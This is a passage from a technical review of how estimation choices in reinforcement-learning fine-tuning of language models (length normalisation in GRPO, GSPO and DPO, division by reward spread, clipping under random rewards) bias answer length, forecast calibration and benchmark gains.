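$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},\qquad \nabla_\theta s=s\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

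Here x is the question, y is the answer and |y| is the answer's length. The exponent keeps the ratio near 1 for long answers, but it also multiplies the gradient by 1/|y|.

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss. Answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. The researchers attribute the shortening to clipping. GSPO clips whole answers, and with the usual limits it removes more wrong answers from the update than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and among those, dividing the loss by length favours short ones.

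Their repair, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. This is almost a clean counterfactual test of the division, since the checker and the rest of the method stay the same:

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7 | 83.6 |

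Removing the division made answers longer here, but it made them shorter in Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Both results are consistent with the derivation, because the division favours shorter answers when they are right and longer answers when they are wrong. Whether answers get longer or shorter overall depends on which group contributes more to the update. A developer therefore can't conclude from falling answer lengths that the bias is absent.

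The claim that the effect is small in GRPO has less support. Liu, Yin and colleagues reason that right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each GRPO update, but they did not test GRPO without the division. The advantages in a group add up to zero, which left the average length unchanged in the first example. But right answers still became shorter and wrong answers longer, and in the example with lengths of 100, 200 and 400 the average changed too. Nohara and colleagues' results suggest that the effect can be large when a model's answers vary widely in length.

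LUSPO also keeps the exponent in the ratio. Suppose training has made every token of two answers 1 per cent more likely. A 100-token answer is then 2.7 times as likely as before and a 400-token answer about 54 times, but GSPO gives both a ratio of 1.01. *VESPO* (2026) criticises this as a separate length bias, because a short answer whose probability has changed a little can get the same weight as a long one whose probability has changed a lot. The problem disappears with only one update per batch, since every ratio is then 1.

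### Which average is neutral

A common alternative to GRPO's average is to add up the losses of all tokens in a group or batch and divide by the total number of tokens. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, uses this method to keep long answers from avoiding penalties. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) instead recommends averaging within each answer first. Verma attributes the length bias to the average over all tokens and cites Dr. GRPO as a method built to remove this bias.

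The derivation supports *Gazal-R1* on this point. Verma correctly objects that a long answer has more influence when every token counts equally, but the same is true of the exact gradient. This influence applies to penalties as well as rewards, so it doesn't favour length. Verma also describes long wrong answers whose penalty is spread thinly over many tokens, but averaging within each answer is what causes this. Following Verma's advice because answers were growing without becoming more accurate could make the problem worse.

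Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object to both averages. With an average over all tokens, the total weight on right or wrong answers depends on how long they are. If wrong answers are longer, they dominate the update. Huang and colleagues instead average over the tokens of right answers and of wrong answers separately, then weight the two averages by the number of answers in each set.

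The table compares the methods on the original group of four and on a second group, which has two right answers of 100 tokens each and two wrong answers of 400 each. The ratios compare the size of the weight on a single token.

| Method | First group: short right to long right | Second group: short right to long wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Average over all tokens | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
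| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Balanced aggregation | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

If a neutral method is one that follows the gradient of the expected reward, every ratio should be 1 to 1. A constant divisor meets this standard exactly. An average over all tokens meets it within a group, but each token counts for less in a group with more tokens. This remaining bias is small if the program divides by one total for a large batch, because that total varies little. *Gazal-R1* mentions slight variations that arise because its program divides by the total of a smaller local batch. Huang and colleagues classify Dr. GRPO with the average over all tokens, but Dr. GRPO differs in using a constant divisor.

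By this standard, what Huang and colleagues call a bias of the all-token average is part of the correct gradient. They note that the loss stayed far above zero with this average and close to zero with the other two. But before the policy changes, the loss is the negative average of the advantages. In the second group it is (800 − 200)/1,000, or 0.6, because the wrong answers have more tokens. Averaging within each answer makes the loss zero whatever the lengths. The plotted loss therefore confirms that wrong answers were longer, but not that the update went in a wrong direction.

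A neutral update may still be noisy. Shen and colleagues note that Dr. GRPO accepts higher variance in exchange for less bias. Huang and colleagues compared the three averages with everything else unchanged, and their results are mixed. These are average accuracies over six benchmarks, first at the best point in training and then at the end:

| Training data and model | Within each answer | Over all tokens | Balanced |
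|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8, 34.5 | 36.0, 33.6 | 36.3, 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5, 44.8 | 48.8, 43.6 | 49.3, 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1, 31.7 | 35.4, 32.9 | 34.2, 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1, 46.1 | 48.4, 43.5 | 48.8, 46.4 |

Peak scores differ by little more than a point. The balanced average finished highest in three of four settings, and the average over all tokens lost the most accuracy after its peak in all four. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, which makes averaging within each answer harmful, while Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap between right and wrong answers.

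The balanced average gives every token in a group's right answers one weight and every token in its wrong answers another. Schwab's theorem shows that with fixed weights of this kind, the average update still raises the success rate, which helps explain why the balanced average can work despite not being neutral. The theorem does not cover the balanced average exactly, because its weights are recalculated for each group.

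### Length in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It gives each answer a score s, and its loss depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$s(y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad \text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)$$

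Here y_w is the answer the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference model. The score is a sum over tokens and is not divided by length. If training makes every token 1 per cent more likely than under the reference model, a 400-token answer scores about 4β and a 100-token answer about β. Small changes in each token's probability can therefore create a large gap between the scores of a long answer and a short one.

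The sum follows exactly from the Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty, so it isn't a mistake in the way that GRPO's division is. It favours long answers only if the labels do, but they often do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity if preferred answers are usually longer, and it presents the length division in another method, SimPO, as a direct remedy.

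SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. It has no reference model, so if it used the total instead, it would give most long answers low scores, just as Dumoulin and colleagues' synthetic labeler almost always picked the shorter sentence. DPO avoids this problem by comparing each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model.

SimPO's division by length also changes the weight of each token. If the preferred answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, each token in the rejected answer gets four times the weight of a token in the preferred one, whereas DPO weights them equally.

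A per-token average may also favor some lengths over others. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that later tokens in a response tend to be more predictable, which gives long responses higher average log-probabilities. If this also holds for the answers in preference data, SimPO starts out scoring long answers higher. It would then learn less from pairs in which the labeler chose the long answer, because that answer already scores higher, and more from pairs in which the labeler chose the short one. This would push the model towards shorter answers, but a comparison with DPO couldn't confirm it, because SimPO differs from DPO in also dropping the reference model.

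Neither formula can show why labelers chose the longer answer. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove that a quality that makes answers better and a bias that all labelers share cannot be distinguished from votes alone. Their method includes a term for each labeler's bias towards a chosen attribute, such as length, and estimates these terms during training. The votes determine how the labelers' biases differ but not their average. Someone has to set that average, for instance by keeping the reference model's rate of long answers or by choosing a target rate.

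The training procedure can also magnify a bias that labelers really have. Ferrara and colleagues added names to the ends of answers and simulated labelers who favoured some of the names. With the average bias, a labeler choosing between two equally good answers would pick the one with a favoured name about 73 per cent of the time. DPO took a policy that used favoured and other names equally often and trained it to use favoured names 96 per cent of the time. Suppose labelers shared a much weaker preference for length and chose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 57 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic as in the hedging example, training with a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a long answer by about 17.

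On MultiPref, with real labelers, their method removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality. The rest could come from a bias the method missed or from a real advantage of longer answers.

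## Dividing rewards by their spread

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which can make a model overconfident about uncertain events even when the reward favours honest probabilities. The division changes only how much weight each group gets relative to the others, but those weights matter because a forecaster has to learn from many groups with conflicting outcomes.

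### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. It is strictly proper if reporting the true probability gives a higher average score than reporting anything else. One example is the log-likelihood reward, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If an event has a true chance p and the forecast is p̂, the average reward is

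$$p\log\hat p+(1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

The slope of the expected log score with respect to the forecast p̂ is p/p̂ − (1−p)/(1−p̂), which is zero only when p̂ equals the true probability p. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, an honest forecast scores −0.61 on average, compared with −0.76 for a forecast of 90 per cent and −1.39 for one of 99 per cent. The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is also strictly proper when its negative is the reward.

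A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. If training on a strictly proper score produces a model that gives such events a 99 per cent chance, the reward can't have caused its overconfidence.

### Overconfidence with an honest reward

Bereket and Leskovec tested several training methods on yes-or-no questions with partly random answers. In a synthetic test, they split 10,000 questions into 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. A toy model saw the category and picked a probability between 1 and 99 per cent. The researchers trained it with PPO, GRPO, GRPO without dividing rewards by their spread, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group.

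They then repeated the comparison on data from real gene experiments, using Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model had to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. The test questions were about genes that had not been targets in training.

To measure calibration, they sorted forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gaps between each bin's mean forecast and the actual frequency, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50 per cent.

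| Training method | Synthetic: calibration error | Synthetic: accuracy | Genes: calibration error | Genes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the synthetic test, GRPO pushed the forecast to 99 per cent for every category with a rate above one half, and to 1 per cent for every category below. Rates above one half average about 75 per cent when they are spread evenly, so a forecast of 99 is about 24 points too high on average, which matches the measured error. An accuracy check would have missed this because it counts forecasts of 51 and 99 per cent the same. GRPO also made the forecasts somewhat worse at ranking cases. The chance that a random "yes" case got a higher forecast than a random "no" case fell from 0.82 to 0.75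 in the synthetic test and from 0.72 to 0.69 in the gene test.

This is one of the cleanest counterfactual tests of an estimation procedure, because only the divisor changed. Clipping made no difference in the synthetic test. The size of the error in the gene test depends partly on when training stopped. GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the step where the other methods did best, because they wanted to see how it changed with further training. A developer who stopped GRPO at its own best step would probably have got a less overconfident model.

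### Why the penalty for being wrong shrinks

The program scores every forecast in a group against the same outcome, so the spread of the rewards depends on which outcome occurred. Suppose most forecasts are above 50 per cent. If the event happens, the rewards are logarithms of large probabilities and lie close together. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are logarithms of small probabilities and lie far apart. The penalty for misplaced confidence is therefore divided by a larger number than the reward for justified confidence is.

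Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation for large groups. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the average advantage of a forecast p̂ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A(\hat p)]\approx p\,\frac{\log\hat p-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+(1-p)\,\frac{\log(1-\hat p)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if it doesn't. Without the two divisors, the formula gives the true advantage.

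If a group contains forecasts of 60, 70 and 80 per cent for an event with a 70 per cent chance, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.118 when the event happens and 0.284 when it doesn't.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average advantage, no division | Average advantage, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | +0.017 | +0.08 |
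| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.012 | +0.45 |

Only the honest forecast has a positive advantage without the division, but the exaggerated forecast has by far the largest advantage with it. The division changes the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 5.95 and 1.06, which are in the same proportions as the weights for an event with an 85 per cent chance.

The target then changes as the forecasts change. If the forecasts cluster tightly around some value m, then σ₀/σ₁ is about m/(1−m), so the target odds are about the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. When m is 50 per cent, the target equals the true chance. When m is 70 per cent, the target is about 84 per cent, and when m reaches 84 per cent, the target is about 93 per cent. For any event with a chance above one half, the target is higher than the current forecast, so the forecast climbs until it reaches the highest value allowed.

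The same ratio holds for any smooth, strictly proper score. When the true chance is m, a forecast of m must have the best expected score, so the score's slopes for the two outcomes must be in the ratio m to 1−m. Bereket and Leskovec expected the bias to extend to such scores and found it in simulated advantages with the Brier score, but left a general proof to future work.

The effect is exact in groups of two, where dividing by the spread turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, the higher forecast gets the higher reward 70 per cent of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4, whether the forecasts are 60 and 70 per cent or 98 and 99 per cent.

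### Forecasts with several outcomes

In October 2026, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. If q(k) is the true chance of outcome k, and σₖ is the spread of the rewards when k occurs, the division makes training aim for

$$\tilde q(k)=\frac{q(k)/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q(j)/\sigma_j}$$

The target matches the true probabilities only if the spread is the same for every outcome. Otherwise the division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it, or move probability from one outcome to another. If likelier outcomes always have smaller spreads, the division sharpens or preserves the forecast. It can flatten the forecast when a model starts out favouring the wrong outcome. For example, if the model's forecasts cluster around 30 per cent for an event with a 70 per cent chance, the target is 50 per cent. Ye and colleagues note that the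 formula doesn't describe a single objective for the whole of training, because the spreads change as the model learns.

They tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a language model with 106 billion parameters, which searched an archive of dated news articles and then gave probabilities for real events. They trained it with two rewards, the Brier score and the log score, each with and without dividing by the spread. The table gives average Brier scores on 230 later events, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. The untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every option the same probability scored 0.771.

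| Reward used in training | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division left the model with a worse score than it started with, partly because of how its answers were formatted. In the run trained on the Brier score, the model with the division gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, compared with 3 without it. Each unusable answer received the worst score, and together they account for roughly half the gap in that row. In the log-score runs, unusable answers were about equally rare with and without the division, so the gap there comes from the forecasts themselves.

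The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts were too sharp, as in the two-outcome case. The log reward also had a small flaw. The program treated any probability below 0.1 per cent as 0.1 per cent, which removed the penalty for rounding a very unlikely outcome down to zero, but both log-score runs had this flaw. The confidence intervals cover variation between events, not between training runs. The proof also assumes that all forecasts in a group use the same evidence, whereas the actual forecasts came from different searches.

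*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. Removing the division from the training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its scores for expressing uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average.

### Easy and hard questions

For mathematics problems with fixed answers, each group belongs to a different question, and dividing by the spread gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. They point out that reinforcement learning programs commonly normalise advantages over a whole batch, so every question has the same divisor, whereas GRPO uses a separate divisor for each question.

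"More weight" here means more than in the gradient of the average success rate. It doesn't mean that the hardest questions dominate the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of G answers are correct, the update for a question is exactly

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The terms s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average directions that would make the right and the wrong answers more likely. Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. With eight answers, a question with one right answer gets a factor of 0.33, and an evenly split question gets 0.50. Without the division, the factors are 0.11 and 0.25. The evenly split question has the larger factor either way, but the division reduces the ratio between the two. The size of the update also depends on how much the right and wrong answers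 differ.

The earlier comparison, in which going from 1 to 2 per cent correct counts about four times as much as going from 50 to 51, assumes very large groups. The bias is much weaker in small groups, because a hard question usually produces no correct answer and therefore no update. In very large groups, a question with a 5 per cent success rate gets 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50 per cent rate. With eight answers, Bay and Yearick's exact formula implies only 1.3 times the weight, and no question can get more than about 1.43 times. With 16 answers, the maximum is about twice the weight of a 50 per cent question. Increasing the group size to reduce noise therefore also shifts the goal towards questions with very low or very high success rates.

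Bay and Yearick applied the large-group objective to Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. Dividing rewards by their spread raised the share of the gradient that came from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. By the same reasoning, the shift should be smaller with groups of eight. In a simulation of 6,000 questions, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them. A developer who cares most about hard questions may well want this bias.

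Dividing rewards by their spread can have too small an effect on overall accuracy to detect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters on GSM8K for 80 steps. Removing both of GRPO's divisions gave accuracies of 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs, compared with 52.6 per cent for standard GRPO. The difference was no larger than the variation between runs, and such a short test is weak evidence about longer training.

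### The case for keeping the division

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the spread as a practical way to adapt the step size to each question, with larger steps where the rewards vary little and smaller steps where they vary a lot. One of the paper's algorithms also draws questions more often when their rewards vary more. The extra draws and the smaller steps roughly cancel, so on average this algorithm should weight questions much as the plain success rate does. Adaptive steps therefore don't require a bias towards very easy and very hard questions.

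Removing the division can also make training fail. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with separate rewards for a correct call and a correct format. Over five runs, standard GRPO produced the right format 76 per cent of the time on average. Removing the division lowered average accuracy by only about a point, but it lowered the format figure to 0 per cent, below the untrained model's 5 per cent. One possible reason is that the responses in some groups differ only in format. The division enlarges those differences, and without it they may be outweighed by differences in correctness. *GDPO* gets better results than either method by normalising each reward separately before adding them.

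The division is least suitable when rewards are noisy and close together. If a reward model gives four answers scores of 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, dividing by the spread produces the same advantages as scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A difference that may be noise then changes the policy as much as a real one. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when training used a reward model of this kind, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

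For forecasting, using one divisor for the whole batch seems a sensible compromise. It keeps the scale of updates steady, and because it barely depends on any one question's outcome, it should bias the forecasts very little.

### Guessing when "I don't know" earns nothing

Models can also sound too confident because of how they are scored, rather than because of the estimation procedure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing is always the better choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading.

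They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1−p)t/(1−t) on average, which is positive only when p is above t. A threshold of 90 per cent requires a penalty of 9 points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how the choice of score can decide whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. They gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions. The safeguard had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. These are the average scores when the questions didn't mention how they would be graded:

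| Model | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, safeguard | 1-point penalty, no safeguard | 1-point penalty, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when errors were penalized. Stating the penalty in the instructions did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The study tested finished models, so it shows which behaviour the scores favour but not how much of the models' guessing came from training on those scores.

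Developers can build the same remedy into the training reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a model for saying "I don't know" and finds that a moderate reward can substantially reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

GRPO's division could undo such a repair. Suppose a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a model abstains in half of its attempts at a question and gives the same guess in the other half. If the guess is right, the rewards are 1 and 0, and after the division the guess gets an advantage of +1. If the guess is wrong, the rewards are −9 and 0, but dividing by the larger spread shrinks the guess's advantage to −1. Over many such questions, training would favour guessing whenever the guess was more than 50 per cent likely to be right, instead of the intended 90 per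 cent. Ye and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying all the scores for one outcome by a constant changes the best forecast but leaves the divided advantages the same, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the divisor.

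## Training on random rewards

Random rewards make the counterfactual test unusually simple. If a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, the reward contains no judgement for the model to learn from, so any change that recurs across runs must come from the procedure, the starting model or the data. Some models trained this way became much better at mathematics, and researchers still disagree about why.

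### A 21-point gain from coin tosses

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer had a 50 per cent chance of a reward. The table compares this random reward with other rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
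| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards given with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 all eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one problem in each batch of 64 had any rewarded answer, and the rest contributed nothing to the update. With a probability of 0, the model did not change.

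The gains did not carry over well to other models or newer tests. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but the gain was much smaller on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. True rewards still did clearly better than random ones on AIME 2025.

The most visible change was that the model wrote Python code in more of its answers to MATH-500. Random rewards gradually raised the share with code from 65.0 to 95.6 per cent. The model could not run the code, so it also made up the output. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 per cent. If both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5 per cent, accounting for nearly half the gain. That estimate is rough,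 because the model may have used code mostly on easier problems. But when Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer by announcing a Python solution, its score rose to 64.4 per cent.

### How clipping could favour common tokens

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so when rewards are assigned by coin toss, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero. Without clipping, the average update is also zero. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping makes it nonzero.

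Clipping ignores an update that would move a token's probability further outside the permitted band, but keeps one that would move it back. With the usual band of 20 per cent either way, the possible updates are:

| New probability divided by old | Answer rewarded | Answer not rewarded | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | ignored | down | down |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | up | down | none |
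| Below 0.8 | up | ignored | up |

In symbols, with ρ as the ratio of new to old probability, the average update for a token is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta J]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(\rho)\,\nabla_\theta\rho\big],\qquad g(\rho)=\begin{cases}+1 & \rho<0.8\\ 0 & 0.8\le\rho\le 1.2\\ -1 & \rho>1.2\end{cases}$$

Here μ is half the average size of an advantage. When a fair coin decides the rewards for sixteen answers, μ is about 0.48. Shao and colleagues made eight updates for every 1,024 answers, so the ratio could leave the band.

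The clipping band is proportional to the old probability, so it is much narrower for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a ceiling of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down. A token at 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024, and once it passes that, rewards no longer raise its probability but penalties still lower it. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping holds back rare tokens and lets common ones become more likely, which concentrates the policy on what it already tends to write.

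These ceilings alone do not show which token clipping favors, because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the token at 0.85 has only one alternative, at 0.15, whose band runs from 0.12 to 0.18. The alternative leaves its band if the common token rises above 0.88 or falls below 0.82, and in either case clipping pushes it back toward the band. Both limits are 0.03 away from 0.85, so neither token has an obvious advantage.

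A weaker bias towards common tokens could still arise. A rare token's probability reaches its ceiling when it grows by a factor of 1.2, but reaches its floor only when it shrinks by a factor of 1.25. If the probability fluctuates by random factors, it should hit the ceiling more often and fall overall. The formula shows the direction of each push, but the total effect depends on how often tokens leave the band.

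Shao and colleagues presented this mechanism as a hypothesis in the original paper of June 2025. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they present it as the explanation and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Runs without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping directly by training on random rewards without it. They did this in three ways: deleting the clipping term from the code, using more answers in each update, or sampling fewer answers at a time. The last two methods left only one update per batch, which kept clipping from taking effect.

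Averaged over several runs, none of the three versions without clipping improved accuracy meaningfully, while runs with clipping gained consistently. The average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it. Each version has a weakness as a counterfactual test. The two single-update versions made only an eighth as many updates, so a slow change might not have had time to appear. Deleting the clipping term kept the number of updates the same, but the results varied enormously, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance.

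This variation is expected, because unbiased noise can move a single run far from its starting point, as it did in Chung and colleagues' experiments. Only an average over many runs can show a consistent bias.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved on MATH-500, and runs with clipping could decline. In their runs, clipping affected only about one token in a thousand on average, and the rate never exceeded 0.2 per cent.

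From these figures they calculate that the correction made by clipping is at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped training signal, and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything. The ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because with random rewards the larger signal is noise, which tends to cancel out, while a bias accumulates. A consistent bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would equal the accumulated noise after about 17², or 289, independent answers, which is less than one batch in Shao and colleagues' runs. But 17 is a minimum, and the bias may not always have the same direction, so its effect could still be negligible. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against Shao and colleagues' account than the calculation is.

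### Clipping and certainty

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping mainly makes a model's output more deterministic. They measured entropy, which is lower when a policy concentrates its probability on fewer outputs. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

Their theory explains why entropy can rise when the reward is pure noise. In a choice between two options, a small unclipped update lowers entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 82 per cent, and raises it if the probability is higher. A language model gives many of its tokens a probability close to 1, so random rewards can raise its entropy, though clipping limits the increase.

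More certainty does not guarantee more accuracy. Chen and colleagues saw scores improve both when entropy rose and when it fell. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. Clipping also keeps training stable, as intended. Without it, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150 when its updates became too large.

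In both sets of experiments, clipping made the model more likely to produce its usual outputs, but the two groups disagree about whether this is why the scores rose. Bereket and Leskovec had found no effect of clipping on calibration in their synthetic forecasting test, but their reward carried real information about the outcomes, and that information could outweigh a small bias from clipping.

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation for the gains, which is that stronger models write fewer wrong answers for the coin to reward. They measure the harm done by random rewards as the advantage that correct answers lose, compared with a perfect checker. If c of G answers are correct, the average loss, before any division by the spread, is

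$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

With sixteen answers, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. When c of G answers are correct, a perfect checker would give the correct ones a total advantage of exactly c(G − c)/G. This equals the loss, so coin-toss rewards remove the whole signal on average, however accurate the model is. The strong model loses less only because its signal would have been smaller under a perfect checker, and a weak model with two correct answers out of sixteen also loses 1.75. The formula may help explain why accurate models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve.

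### Memorised questions and low starting scores

The gains could also come from the choice of test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8 per cent. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of these incomplete questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a set of questions released later, neither model could complete any of the questions. The obvious explanation is that Qwen's training data included many of the MATH-500 questions and their solutions.

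Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards help Qwen retrieve these memorised answers, and they use the clipping mechanism to explain how. The tokens of a memorised answer already have high probabilities, which clipping would let grow further. In their new arithmetic problems, typical tokens had probabilities of about 0.5, with a clipping band from 0.4 to 0.6, and they expect clipping to have little effect there. The doubts about the clipping mechanism also apply to this part of their account.

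To test the idea, they generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five-step and ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards that favoured wrong results quickly ruined the model's performance.

The result is consistent with memorisation but could have other causes, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. They are long calculations, often with many decimal places, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses. A habit that helps with competition problems might be useless for these calculations even if the model had memorised nothing.

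The untrained model's score also depended heavily on the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better without the chat template, the standard markers that wrap a user's question. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them reported starting scores well below those in official or standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

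Shao and colleagues found the same sensitivity. When they replaced the normal prompt with one containing the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum", the untrained model's score rose from 49.4 to 68.8 per cent, only 2 points below its score after training on random rewards. Formatting explains part of the low starting score, because only 78.9 per cent of answers under the normal prompt had a final result in readable form. If the unreadable answers had been right as often as the others, the score would have been about 63 per cent.

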